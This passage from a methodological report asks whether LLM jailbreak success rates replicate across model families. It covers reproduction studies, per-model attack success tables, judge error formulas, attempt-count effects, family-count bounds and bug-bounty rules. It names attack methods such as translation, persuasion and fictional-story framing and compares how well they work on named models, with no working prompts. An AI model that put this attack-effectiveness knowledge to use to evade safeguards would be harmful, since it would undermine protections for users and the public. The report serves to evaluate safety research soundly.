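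None of these shifts is large, and the rule is sensible because a coding mistake is more likely to break an attack than to improve it, so a low score is a better sign of a mistake than a high one. But a rebuild that beats the original may also have departed from it, for example by retrying more often. The team examined one of the four large overshoots by hand and found the core of the attack intact, with a few small differences, such as a fixed temperature where the original varied it. It is still unclear why this rebuild scored 13.5 points too high.

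Keeping the better of two scores also inflates the result by chance. If the true success rate is 80% and each run uses 50 requests, the higher score from two runs of the same code will average about three points above the true rate. This may account for part of the 8.6-point gain.

### What the original code added

The team rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper and the original code. Using the code raised the mean ASR from 66.5% to 86.3%. The published mean for the same five attacks was 77.0%.

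The figures for each attack show this more clearly. Those for the paper-only version come from subtracting the reported gain from the main result, and the column means differ slightly from the ones above:

| Attack | Published ASR | Rebuilt from the paper | Rebuilt with the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 51.4 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 68.0 | 53.2 | 88.0 |
| 3 | 48.0 | 54.3 | 64.4 |
| 4 | 87.1 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
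| 5 | 82.1 | 81.8 | 87.0 |

On these figures, the version rebuilt from the paper alone was closer to the published ASR for four of the five attacks. The project's software page nevertheless describes the higher scores as improved fidelity, although a higher ASR means a stronger attack, which isn't the same as a more faithful copy. The team chose these five partly because they showed some of the largest gains over the published figures, so exceeding the published ASR by this much is probably not typical of all 22 attacks with code.

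Reproducing the first attack, an elaborate one that runs over several turns of conversation, depended heavily on having the code. A tester with only the paper would have concluded that about half of the published successes could not be reproduced. In a separate test, the team kept the code available but had a different language model write the plan, and the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 46%. With no plan, the rate was 94%. A failed reproduction may therefore reflect a poor rebuild more than a false result.

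A matching ASR doesn't prove that a rebuild is faithful either, because two different versions of an attack can succeed equally often. The team therefore also compared four rebuilds with the original code on eight criteria, and all four passed. For a fifth attack, which rewords a request up to 20 times, they followed three requests through both versions. Both succeeded on the same two requests and failed on the third.

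### The same attacks on ten targets

The second part of the study ran all 30 attacks on ten targets. The requests all came from AdvBench, a public collection, and GPT-4o was the only judge. Each attack ran afresh on each target, so most of these tests are method re-runs. Sixteen of the attacks build a single prompt without searching, so their tests are closer to transfer tests.

Every attack kept the number of attempts from its own paper. Differences between attacks may therefore reflect how many tries each one had, but this doesn't affect comparisons of one attack across targets. The paper describes five of the ten targets in some detail. The figures are success rates in per cent:

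| Target | Developer | Released | Mean ASR over 30 attacks | What the paper adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenAI | 2023 | 78.8 | Never below 50 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 2024 | 74.5 | |
| Qwen3-14B | Alibaba | 2025 | 71.4 | |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 2025 | 29.5 | From 0 to 94, with six attacks at 0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | 2025 | 9.13 | Highest 82, with 15 attacks at 0 |

These differences are much larger than the reproduction errors. One attack succeeded on every request to Qwen3-14B and on none to GPT-OSS-120B. The same attack had scored 90.6% on GPT-4o, its original target, close to the published 92.0%. Another had scored 42.0% on GPT-4, against a published 41.6%, but failed completely on GPT-5.1. Both published results were sound, but they did not predict how the attacks would perform on some of the other models.

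According to the conference slides for *Jailbreak Foundry*, close agreement in the original settings makes the later comparisons credible. This agreement does make a broken rebuild a less likely cause of a low score. But 29 of the 30 original tests used OpenAI models, so it is weak evidence that the software handles other models correctly. A wrong chat template, for example, could make a model appear to resist an attack. A similar fault might also explain the 15 zeros on GPT-OSS-120B, although the software can't have failed altogether there, because two attacks succeeded on 82% and 51.1% of requests.

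The team also grouped the attacks by how they search for a prompt, and reported that the best kind of search depends on the target. On GPT-4, attacks that revise their prompts after seeing the target's answers averaged 71.5%, against 45.0% for attacks that try many independent variants. On GPT-5.1, the first kind averaged 26.8% and the second 50.9%.

This reversal rests on very few attacks. Only five try independent variants, and two of those are versions of one method from the same paper, which scored 94% and 90% on GPT-5.1. The other three must have averaged

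(5 × 50.9 − 94 − 90) / 3 = 23.5%

which is slightly below the 26.8% for attacks that revise their prompts. So GPT-5.1 is certainly weak against this one method, but there is little sign that it is weak against independent variants in general.

### One developer, half the targets

*Jailbreak Foundry* reports that 20 of the 30 attacks reached an ASR of at least 50% on at least six targets, and describes the strongest attacks as working across diverse families. However, five of the ten targets are OpenAI's: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B. An attack could therefore reach 50% on six targets with only one model from another developer among them.

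The evidence is better than that minimum. The paper names only two attacks that passed 50% on GPT-OSS-120B. If any other attack succeeded on six targets, at most four of them were OpenAI models, so at least two came from elsewhere, though possibly from the same developer. With the same two possible exceptions, the 15 attacks that reached 50% on at least seven targets must have worked on at least three models from outside OpenAI. Counting developers rather than models for each attack would have supported the claim about families much better.

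A model's developer was also a poor predictor of its resistance. Mean ASR on OpenAI's models ranged from 9.13% to 78.8%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B differed by only 7.4 points. One attack succeeded on every request to GPT-3.5 Turbo but on only 2% of requests to GPT-OSS-120B. A tester who chose GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3-14B to represent two families would have found the attacks highly effective on both, and would have seen a far narrower range of results than one who chose two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-OSS-120B.

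These five models may well belong to several families under the strict definition, but OpenAI doesn't publish enough about their origins to tell. Either way, testing a second family can't replace testing a newer or differently trained model from the first.

Age explains only some of the spread. The two most resistant models date from 2025, but so does Qwen3-14B, on which the attacks worked nearly as well as on GPT-4o. Capability doesn't account for the spread. Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable targets tend to resist better, but GPT-OSS-120B resisted these attacks far more often than GPT-5.1, which is generally more capable. Differences in safety training are a likely reason, though the study can't test this.

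No target is newer than 2025, so the averages may not describe the models now in use. A later test by the research organisation FAR.AI suggests that newer models still differ widely. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published in July, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four newer models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the test, and no universal jailbreak was found for either at less than an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both jailbroken. The test measured cost instead of ASR and used more dangerous requests, so its results can't be added to the table above. It also included only one model per developer, so it can't show whether newer models from the same developer differ as much as OpenAI's older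 ones did.

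## Eight attacks, three models and three judges

Jailbreak Foundry used the same judge for all ten of its targets. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using 50 requests from AdvBench, and applied three judges to the same attacks. Their comparison shows how much an apparent replication can depend on the judge.

The simplest judge, keyword matching, counts a response as a success if it contains none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals. The second is a classifier that other researchers had trained on human preferences between pairs of answers. The third is a language model, Qwen3-30B, which rates how specific and convincing each answer is. These are some of the success rates, in per cent:

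| Attack | Judge | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Keywords | 92 | 100 | 96 |
| | Classifier | 50 | 80 | 58 |
| | Model | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Persuasion | Keywords | 26 | 92 | 68 |
| | Classifier | 0 | 18 | 2 |
| | Model | 22 | 100 | 36 |
| Guided revision | Keywords | 88 | 96 | 90 |
| | Classifier | 60 | 44 | 34 |
| | Model | 8 | 34 | 20 |
| Mean of all eight attacks | Keywords | 45 | 87 | 74 |
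| | Classifier | 15 | 28 | 18 |
| | Model | 10 | 47 | 23 |

### Translation: 96% or 2.7%

The translation attack translates each request into four rarely used languages and the answers back into English. Across the three models, keyword matching counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%), while the model judge counted four (2.7%). A tester using the keyword list would report that the attack replicates on every model, while one using the model judge would report that it fails on all of them. The second tester would also report that the attack does worse on Vicuna than no attack, because the same judge counted 12 successes there on the plain requests.

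For each of the 50 requests, Nguyen and colleagues read the Vicuna answer that a scoring model had picked for the classifier. In 31 cases, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English. Such an answer contains no refusal phrase, but it doesn't help an attacker. The classifier had counted 40 of the 50 answers as successes, so at least 21 of those 40 were wrong.

The reading doesn't confirm the model judge's figure of 6%, because 19 answers might still have been real successes. The automatic translation back into English may also have garbled some harmful answers. But keyword matching is clearly unsuitable for this attack.

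### The 2024 re-test of a translation attack

Yong, Menghini and Bach claimed in 2023 that translating requests into one rarely used language worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce this and found the outputs "generally vacuous or incoherent". The published example showed only the beginning of an answer, which looked like real instructions. When Souly and colleagues tried a similar request, the full answers contained no usable information.

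They responded with a new scoring rule, which Nguyen and colleagues later gave to their model judge:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. An answer that isn't a refusal but contains nothing useful therefore scores about as low as a refusal. Nguyen and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as successes.

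To test the rule, Souly and colleagues had five people rate each of 1,361 responses from four models. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching scored the responses 0.484 too high on average, while the new rule scored them 0.012 too high. Keyword matching also tended to rank the attacks in the wrong order (its rank correlation with the human order was −0.39, compared with 0.85 for the new rule).

They suggest that attacks which overcome a model's refusals also tend to make its answers worse. To check this, they tried 37 attacks on a model without safety training. Because this model complies anyway, any change in the score had to come from the quality of its answers. The attacks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to produce the poorest answers in this one. They saw the same pattern when they used the attacks to ask GPT-4o harmless exam questions.

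These checks used GPT-4o-mini to apply the rule. Nguyen and colleagues used Qwen3-30B, and they acknowledge that nobody has validated it for this purpose.

### Three models, two families

The three targets represent only two families, since Vicuna counts as Llama. Under the model judge, persuasion succeeded on 22% of requests with Llama 2, 36% with Qwen3 and 100% with Vicuna. With 50 requests per model, the 14-point gap between Llama 2 and Qwen3 could easily be chance, but the 78-point gap between Llama 2 and Vicuna is too large to be chance. A tester who had started with Llama 2 would therefore have learned more by adding Vicuna, from the same family, than by adding Qwen3.

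The 100% is somewhat suspicious, though. The judge gave the highest score to all 50 of Vicuna's answers, which is hard to believe of a seven-billion-parameter model. The scoring instructions tell the judge to choose the higher score when in doubt, and the judge saw the answers to five persuasive prompts per request and kept the best. Qwen3-30B had also written those prompts. The classifier gave the same attack a success rate of 18% on Vicuna. Persuasion worked best on Vicuna according to all three judges, but their success rates differ widely.

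The gap between the two families also changes with the judge. Averaged over the eight attacks, Qwen3 was more vulnerable than Llama 2 by 29 points under keyword matching, 13 under the model judge and 3 under the classifier.

Changing the judge even reversed the order of two models under guided revision, an attack in which another model revises the prompt after seeing the target's answers. The measured success rate was higher on Llama 2 than on Qwen3 with the classifier (60% against 34%), but lower with the model judge (8% against 20%). The second difference is small enough to be chance, so this is only weak evidence of a real reversal. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a larger reversal from work by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, whose attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a ChatGPT judge.

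Nguyen and colleagues also used different temperatures, 0.8 for Llama 2 and Vicuna and 0.6 for Qwen3, so their comparison between families includes a change of settings.

### A judge from the target's own family

The model judge belongs to the same family as one of its targets, Qwen3 8B. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tend to give higher scores to models from their own families, although Llama 3 8B rated its own answers lower than they deserved. That study concerned general answer quality. *CAREBench* (2026) compared several judges on a child-safety test and found no strong evidence that they were more lenient toward models from their own families.

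Such a bias could raise or lower an ASR. A judge that rates answers from its own model family as more acceptable would count fewer successes, while one that rates them as more specific and convincing would count more under the StrongREJECT rule. Excluding judges from the target's family may not remove the bias, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them. Nguyen and colleagues had no model judge from another family apply the same rule, so their results can't show whether Qwen3-30B judged Qwen3 8B differently.

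### How the number of attempts changes the result

The effect of extra attempts on an ASR can be large. If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *K* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*, and

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With *p* = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 400. Two families with the same weakness would therefore score 1% and about 60% if a tester gave the attack one attempt on the first and 90 on the second. Rates measured with different numbers of attempts (*K*) are not comparable.

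Chouldechova and colleagues describe one such published comparison. Huang, Gupta and colleagues reported 89% for their own attack on Llama 2 13B, based on 392 responses per request, and 31% for the string search of Zou and colleagues, based on one response per request.

Real requests differ in difficulty, which makes the effect of *K* harder to predict. On Vicuna, an attack that wraps the request in a fictional story succeeded on 32% of requests with one response each. If every request had the same 32% chance, five responses each would raise the success rate to 1 − 0.68⁵, or about 85%. Nguyen and colleagues measured 66%, presumably because some requests fail nearly every time.

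Comparing models at an equal *K* can therefore still mislead. Suppose each request has a 20% chance of succeeding on each attempt on model A, while on model B a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do. With one attempt, both models score 20%. With 49 attempts, A scores almost 100% and B still scores 20%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this within one model, Llama 2. Raising the temperature hardly changed the success rate for single attempts, except at the highest settings, but it clearly increased the rate for 49 attempts, because more requests had a small chance of success.

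Extra attempts also raise the success rate without any attack. In the main test by Nguyen and colleagues, none of the judges recorded a success when Llama 2 was given the unchanged requests. The team then asked for 100 answers to each request. The share of requests with at least one success rose to 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the model judge. One of the researchers judged the answers by hand, using an informal standard, and put the share at about 42%.

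Chouldechova and colleagues did something similar with 160 requests from a study by Chu, Liu and colleagues. They sampled 50 answers to each unchanged request at a high temperature and got an ASR of 83% on Llama 2 7B. The best of 17 attacks in the original study had scored 88% with about as many attempts. The two studies' judges weren't identical, and some of the requests were hardly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues thought only one of the ten requests on political activities would clearly break OpenAI's rules if answered. Still, most of that 88% may have come from repeated attempts.

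The number of attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. Rewriting, which repeatedly rephrases the request, beat the fictional story on Vicuna by 64% to 32% when rewriting could collect up to 25 responses and the story only one. With at most five responses each, the story won by 66% to 16%. That change also cut rewriting from five starting points to one, so the number of responses doesn't explain the whole reversal.

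### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial. If more patients are alive after two years on a new drug than after three years on the old one, that doesn't show the new drug is better. A larger trial wouldn't help, because the two figures measure survival over different periods.

They likewise treat an ASR as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds under stated conditions, including the kinds of request, what counts as success and the number of attempts. They set two conditions for comparing ASRs. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the probabilities being estimated are meaningful to compare. Comparing an ASR for one attempt with an ASR for 392 attempts fails this condition. The second, measurement validity, is that each ASR accurately measures the probability it is meant to estimate, which it doesn't if the judge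 accepts a translated request as a success.

Every judge makes mistakes, and these may not cancel out even when the same judge scores every target, as the calculation below shows.

### The same judge, different errors

Let *a* be the true success rate of an attack on some target, with one attempt per request. The judge recognises a share TPR (the true positive rate) of the real successes, which contributes TPR × *a* to the ASR. It also wrongly passes a share FPR (the false positive rate) of the failures, which contributes FPR × (1 − *a*). Together,

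expected ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two targets on which the attack truly succeeds half the time. These rates reproduce it:

| | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First target | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 0.45 + 0.15 = 60% |
| Second target | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 0.38 + 0.08 = 46% |

The first target looks 14 points more vulnerable than the second, although the two are equally vulnerable and the judge is right equally often on both. If the targets came from different families, a tester would report a difference between families that doesn't exist.

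The same judge can also hide a real difference. If the attack succeeded on about 27% of requests to the first target, the expected ASR there would be 0.90 × 0.27 + 0.30 × 0.73, or about 46%. The two targets would then have similar measured ASRs, even though the attack worked nearly twice as often on the second.

Families can plausibly cause such differences because their models write differently. Andriushchenko and his co-authors noticed that both of their judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's styles of safe response for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. Answer length may matter too. HarmBench, another public jailbreak benchmark, found lower success rates when targets wrote longer answers. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a harmful answer doesn't normally become harmless by getting longer, so the judge's errors probably depend on length.

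*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured judge errors on four open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. People labelled 6,642 responses that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and they agreed with it on only 1,437. The team then tested other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses from each combination of attack and target. On answers to plain requests, the accuracy of HarmBench's classifier ranged from 45% for Llama 3.1 8B to 58% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 50% for guessing.

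These accuracies understate how well the judges do on responses in general, because the sample left out everything that the first judge had labelled safe, including all the plain refusals that any judge would get right. Souly and colleagues had found the same HarmBench classifier almost unbiased on their own sample. But a comparison of families depends on the difference in accuracy between targets, and a good average on one set of responses evidently doesn't guarantee equal accuracy on each target.

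Even modest judge error rates can distort an ASR. *ATTCK-R* (2026) checked three model judges against 300 labelled conversations and estimated a false positive rate of about 0.12 and a false negative rate of about 0.15 (a TPR of 0.85). It estimates the resulting error in the ASR at about 2.5 points. By the formula above, the error is that small only if the true success rate is between roughly 35% and 54%. If a target resisted every attack, the measured ASR would still be 12%.

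More attempts make false positives worse, because the judge has more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly counts 1% of failed responses as successes would report a success on about 39.5% of requests after 50 independent attempts at each, even if every attempt had failed. False positives could account for part of the 50% success rate they measured with a model judge when they repeated each request 100 times, though the similar estimate by hand suggests that many of those successes were real. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that samples many responses had the highest ASR, but it had the lowest once the team multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of the judge's positive verdicts that people had confirmed.

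If testers know the two error rates for a target, they can solve the formula for the true rate:

*a* = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 and (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60, both 50%. The correction requires human labels for responses from each target, since the error rates may differ between targets. Comparing several automatic judges can't replace those labels, because judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were almost unanimous on some kinds of request but consistently disagreed with the human labels.

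## How many model families a claim needs

In nearly every comparison so far, the measured success of an attack depended heavily on the target model. Strings found on Vicuna worked on MPT but had no effect on Llama 2, and one attack in *Jailbreak Foundry* ranged from 0% to 100% over ten models. The results are hard to pool because some testers sent fixed prompts to new models while others re-ran the method, and some tested close relatives of the source model while others tested models from unrelated developers.

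The judges differed too, and changing the judge can alter a result as much as changing the model family. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, gave three language models the same judging instructions. For one search-based attack, the ASRs ranged from 6% to 88%. A tester who used a different judge for each family could therefore report a gap of 82 percentage points between two equally vulnerable models. Davis and colleagues also tried having a model guess the request from the answer alone. This reduced the range to 12 points but missed some real successes.

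A second family can't make up for a poor judge either. Nguyen and colleagues tested the fictional-story attack on three models from two families. Their classifier counted no successes on any model, while their model judge counted 56 in 150 cases. The judges can't both be right, yet either one alone would suggest that results were broadly similar across the two families.

The number of model families a tester needs depends on the claim, even when the judge and the number of attempts are held constant. Testing one model is enough to show that it can fail, but a claim about the success rate across models requires a panel of families. A second family matters most for the claim that an attack works beyond the model it was developed on.

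### The argument for two

Suppose an attack raises the success rate on family A by 40 points over the plain requests. One can split this gain into two parts:

gain on A = μ + *d*_A

Here μ is the attack's average gain over all families, and *d*_A is the difference between its gain on A and that average. A test on A measures only their sum. The 40 points could be μ = 40 and *d*_A = 0, if the attack works well across families, or μ = 2 and *d*_A = 38, if it exploits something specific to A. Testing more requests on A measures the sum more precisely but doesn't separate μ from *d*_A.

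Nguyen and colleagues' results seem to include the second case. One of their attacks puts examples of compliant answers before the request. The model judge rated it successful on 44% of requests to Vicuna, 20 percentage points more than with no attack. A tester who tried only Vicuna could have reported a fairly effective attack. The same attack succeeded on one of 50 requests to Qwen3. It also failed completely on Llama 2, so the weakness seems specific to Vicuna rather than common to the whole Llama family.

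Results from two families aren't enough to determine μ, because there are three unknowns (μ, *d*_A and *d*_B). But a clear gain on B shows that the attack doesn't work only because of a peculiarity of A, unless B shares that peculiarity. No amount of testing on A alone can show this. Going from one family to two therefore changes what a tester can claim, while adding a third strengthens the case for a general effect.

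### How little two families prove

Say that a family is vulnerable if the attack reaches an ASR that the tester fixed beforehand, and that a share *p* of all families is vulnerable. If the tester draws *k* families independently, the chance that all of them turn out vulnerable is *p*^*k*. The 95% lower bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p*^*k* = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/*k*)

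| Families tested, all vulnerable | Lower bound on the vulnerable share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |

An attack that succeeds on two out of two families could still fail on more than three-quarters of all families. A tester needs five successes in a row to claim that most families are vulnerable, and 29 to claim that nine in ten are. One success and one failure barely narrow down *p*, the share of families that are vulnerable. Excluding 5% at each end, it could be anywhere from about 2.5% to 97.5%.

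The bound is based on the number of families, so counting models instead can inflate it. The ten targets in *Jailbreak Foundry* come from four developers: five from OpenAI, two each from Anthropic and Meta, and one from Alibaba. If an attack succeeded on all ten, counting models would give a lower bound of 74%, while counting developers would give 47%.

An average over two families is even less informative. Suppose an attack has an ASR of 70% on one family and 40% on the other. The mean is 55%, the standard deviation is about 21 points, and the standard error of the mean is 21.2/√2 = 15 points. With only two values, the usual 95% interval multiplies the standard error by 12.7 (from the *t* distribution with one degree of freedom):

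55 ± 12.7 × 15, or about 55 ± 190 points

An ASR must lie between 0 and 100%, so this interval excludes no possible value. The formula assumes normally distributed values, which is a poor fit for percentages. A better method would stay within the possible range, but it would still rely on only two values to estimate how much families differ. If both families had scored 55%, the same formula would give an equally absurd interval of zero width.

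Adding families narrows the interval quickly at first. With the same standard deviation, five families would give an interval of about ±26 points and ten would give about ±15. Testing more requests on the original two families would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the differences between families.

### Whether the development family counts

When someone says that an attack works on two families, they may be including the family on which it was developed, or they may mean two other families.

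On the lenient reading, the family used to develop the attack counts. A claim that includes it is literally true, and success on the source model isn't guaranteed. For example, the strings that Meade and colleagues found on the larger Llama 2 model hardly worked on that model itself. Success on the source model also shows that the attack was running properly, which helps to interpret a failure on another model.

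On the strict reading, only families not used to develop the attack count toward *k*. Researchers usually keep an attack because it worked on the development model, so a success there was likely however many families are vulnerable, and it adds little or nothing to *k*. If an attack works on its development family and one other, *k* = 1 and the lower bound on the share of vulnerable families is 5%, compared with 22% under the lenient count.

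Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) come close to the strict reading in *Jailbreak Distillation*. They ran existing attacks on four development models (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2), selected the prompts that worked on the most of them, and measured success only on other models. The selected prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average across ten held-out models, compared with 53.1% for prompts picked at random from the same pool. Success on several development models is therefore some evidence that a prompt will work on others. However, the held-out models include newer and larger relatives of the development models as well as unseen families, so the 81.8% average doesn't show how well the prompts worked on unrelated models alone.

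Both readings require a test on one model family not used to develop the attack to support the claim that the attack works beyond its source model. They differ when the tester also makes a claim about how common the vulnerability is, because only the strict count makes sense for that claim.

### Choosing the second family

The second family should be one on which the attack would probably fail if it depended on a peculiarity of the first. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that an attack is general and that it exploits such a peculiarity. A general attack would succeed on the second family with a probability of 90%. If the attack exploits a peculiarity, assume that it has a 10% chance on an unrelated, well-defended model but a 60% chance on a relative or a very permissive model. After a success, the probability that the attack is general is

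0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90% with the unrelated model

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60% with the relative or the permissive one

The numbers are invented, but they show why two successes can differ so much in value.

The second family should come from another developer and have a different tokenizer, separate safety training and no known distillation link to the first. A different developer doesn't guarantee the rest. For example, Llama 3's and Qwen's vocabularies both contain nearly all of GPT-4's, so on tokenizer grounds Gemma is probably a better second family than Qwen for an attack developed on Llama 3. Safety training is harder to compare because developers publish little about it, but a tester can at least check that the second model refuses the same requests without the jailbreak.

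The tester should also name the second family and the exact model version before running the test. Otherwise, the tester may be tempted to try several families and report only one where the attack worked. If an attack works on 20% of families, it has a 20% chance of working on a single family chosen in advance, but a tester who tries five families has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of finding at least one success.

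Choosing a second family that differs more from the first makes a success stronger evidence, but it also makes a failure harder to explain, because more has changed at once. A tester who sees a failure can add a third target closer to the source model to narrow down the cause. That extra test is exploratory and doesn't count as support for the original claim.

### A convention, with a related bounty rule

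A minimum of two families is best described as a convention. Evertz and colleagues advise researchers to limit their claims to the models they tested unless they have a "sufficiently diverse and representative sample", but don't say how many models that takes. *Jailbreak Foundry* warns that conclusions from any single model may not generalize, but gives no minimum either.

Bug bounty programmes need more definite rules because they pay for results. Mozilla's 0DIN pays outside researchers who report weaknesses in generative AI systems. Under its terms, updated on 2 October 2026, a bug must affect the latest generation of models, and the affected models should be in common use. The terms set no minimum number of models.

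0DIN now requires a jailbreak to work in at least two of its test categories, such as drug synthesis and copyright violation (Eddings, 2026, *0DIN Expands*). Eddings argues that a jailbreak limited to one category is probably a "tuning artifact" that the developer can simply patch. The argument for testing on a second model family is much the same.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* requires an attack to affect at least one model other than xAI's Grok, Mistral's models and Cohere's Command R, because 0DIN has found these "too willing" to bypass content policies. An attack that works on a single GPT model meets this condition, while one that works only on Grok and Mistral fails it despite covering two developers. The rule excludes successes on models that might have complied with little or no attack, but it doesn't require an attack to work on several families.

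Testers of model families could sensibly adopt that idea. A list of names is a crude way to apply it, since a developer may tighten or loosen a model's safety training with the next release. 0DIN's *Program Scope* already excludes some models by topic, with Grok 4 excluded for illicit substances and copyright violations, and Command R for illicit substances only. Measuring how often each target complies with the plain requests, without a jailbreak, would serve the same purpose and stay up to date.

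### Objections to the two-family rule

The bound requires only that the tester draws model families independently. The families themselves can be related, and they are, since developers train on similar data and sometimes on each other's outputs. Suppose there are 30 families, and an attack works only on three that were trained on the outputs of the same model. If the tester picks two families at random, the chance that both are vulnerable is less than 1%. A tester who picks well-known open models might easily choose two of the three, and would then conclude that at least 22% of families are vulnerable when only 10% are.

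Shared training data is therefore mainly a problem when it influences which models testers pick, or when testers extend the claim to future families. Picking models at random from a published list would solve the first problem. If testers choose by popularity, price or convenience, the bounds in the table are probably too optimistic.

Another objection is that versions can differ as much as families do. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, mean ASR varied by almost 70 points across OpenAI's models, and even two snapshots of GPT-3.5 Turbo differed clearly in the secret-key game. Testing a second family doesn't show whether an attack still works on the first developer's newest model. A tester with four targets could take an older and a newer model from each of two developers, and compare the gap between developers with the gap between versions. With only two targets, a tester who has already used a Llama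 model should add another family to claim that the attack works beyond Llama, or the latest Llama release to claim that it still works on Llama.

Extra targets also cost money. But a tester can often pay for them by sending fewer requests to each one. Suppose that the true ASRs of families have a standard deviation of 20 points, that the average ASR is near 50%, and that the tester can afford 400 requests in total. With *k* families, the standard error of the estimated average, in points, is roughly

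√(20²/*k* + 2,500/400)

This gives about 20 points for one family and about 10 for four families with 100 requests each. The second term, which comes from the limited number of requests, is equally small in both cases.

This calculation fits fixed prompts best. Re-running a method requires a new search on every target and human labels to check the judge on each one, so the fourth family may take nearly as much work as the first. The attack only has to be rebuilt once, however many targets there are, and *Jailbreak Foundry* reports an average of 28 minutes per attack, so rebuilding is no longer a strong reason to stop at one family.

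Finally, a single severe failure matters whether or not it generalizes. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) covered only GPT-5 and offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got the model to answer all ten of its questions on biological and chemical risks. Success on a second model would have earned nothing extra, and rightly so, because the danger lay in GPT-5 itself. 0DIN's scoring leaves room for such cases too. It rates attacks from 0 to 10 as follows:

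score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × share of subjects covered + 0.3 × output quality)

0DIN counts at most five vendors and 45 models. If these limits are the denominators, a second vendor adds 0.5 points, while another model from the same vendor adds only about 0.03. An attack that works on one model can still score about 6.5 if it covers every subject and the output is flawless.

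The two-family rule applies only to claims about models other than the one tested. Someone who finds a dangerous failure should report it to the developer at once, without waiting to test a second family. Repeating the attack on the same target is more useful at that stage. For instance, OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* accepts reports of outside text hijacking a user's AI agent only if the attack works at least half the time.

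## How to report a replication

A report that a jailbreak "replicated" on a second model family should give readers enough detail to repeat the test and rule out other explanations for the result. The closest published guide is the "minimum record for reproduction" in Nguyen and colleagues' study, though they don't claim to have kept every record it lists. The list below adapts it to tests on more than one family.

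### What to record

A commit, in the second row, is the identifier of one exact version of a set of files.

| Item | Reason |
|---|---|
| Kind of test: repeat run, reproduction, transfer test or method re-run | Each supports a different claim |
| Source and target models, with family, snapshot or commit, and quantization | Copies under one name can behave differently, and Evertz and colleagues found most papers too vague to identify the copy |
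| Access route and date | Hosts may add filters or lower the precision, and the date can help to identify the model behind a general name |
| Tokenizer, chat template and system prompt, with token IDs for searched strings | A wrong template can look like resistance, and pasted text may not produce the tokens that the search found |
| Filters on or off | With filters on, the ASR describes the whole system |
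| Temperature, length limit and any reasoning before the answer | These settings change the answers |
| Requests, and how the tester chose them | Some supposedly harmful requests are barely harmful |
| Attempts per request and stopping rule | More attempts give a higher ASR |
| Judge, with version, instructions, threshold and errors on each target | Unequal errors can create or hide a gap between families |
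| What the tester fixed in advance, and any later changes | This separates confirmatory from exploratory results |
| The tester's ties to the developer or the attack's inventors | Either may prefer a particular result |

If a search stops as soon as a judge reports success, that judge affects which answers are available to score. The search may also select prompts that score well with the judge but produce nothing useful from the target. Nguyen and colleagues therefore advise using a separate judge for the final scores where possible, and disclosing any overlap.

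Testers should also record failed calls. Suppose 10 of 100 calls to a commercial model return an error and 45 of the other 90 attacks succeed. The ASR is 45% if the errors count as failed attacks and 50% if the tester drops them.

It is safest to save every prompt, response and verdict. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published definitions of the ASR are often ambiguous and that the accompanying code often leaves out the calculation. Later researchers can rarely correct such problems without very detailed logs. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the data logged in earlier work was not enough for their analysis.

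### Baselines and missing targets

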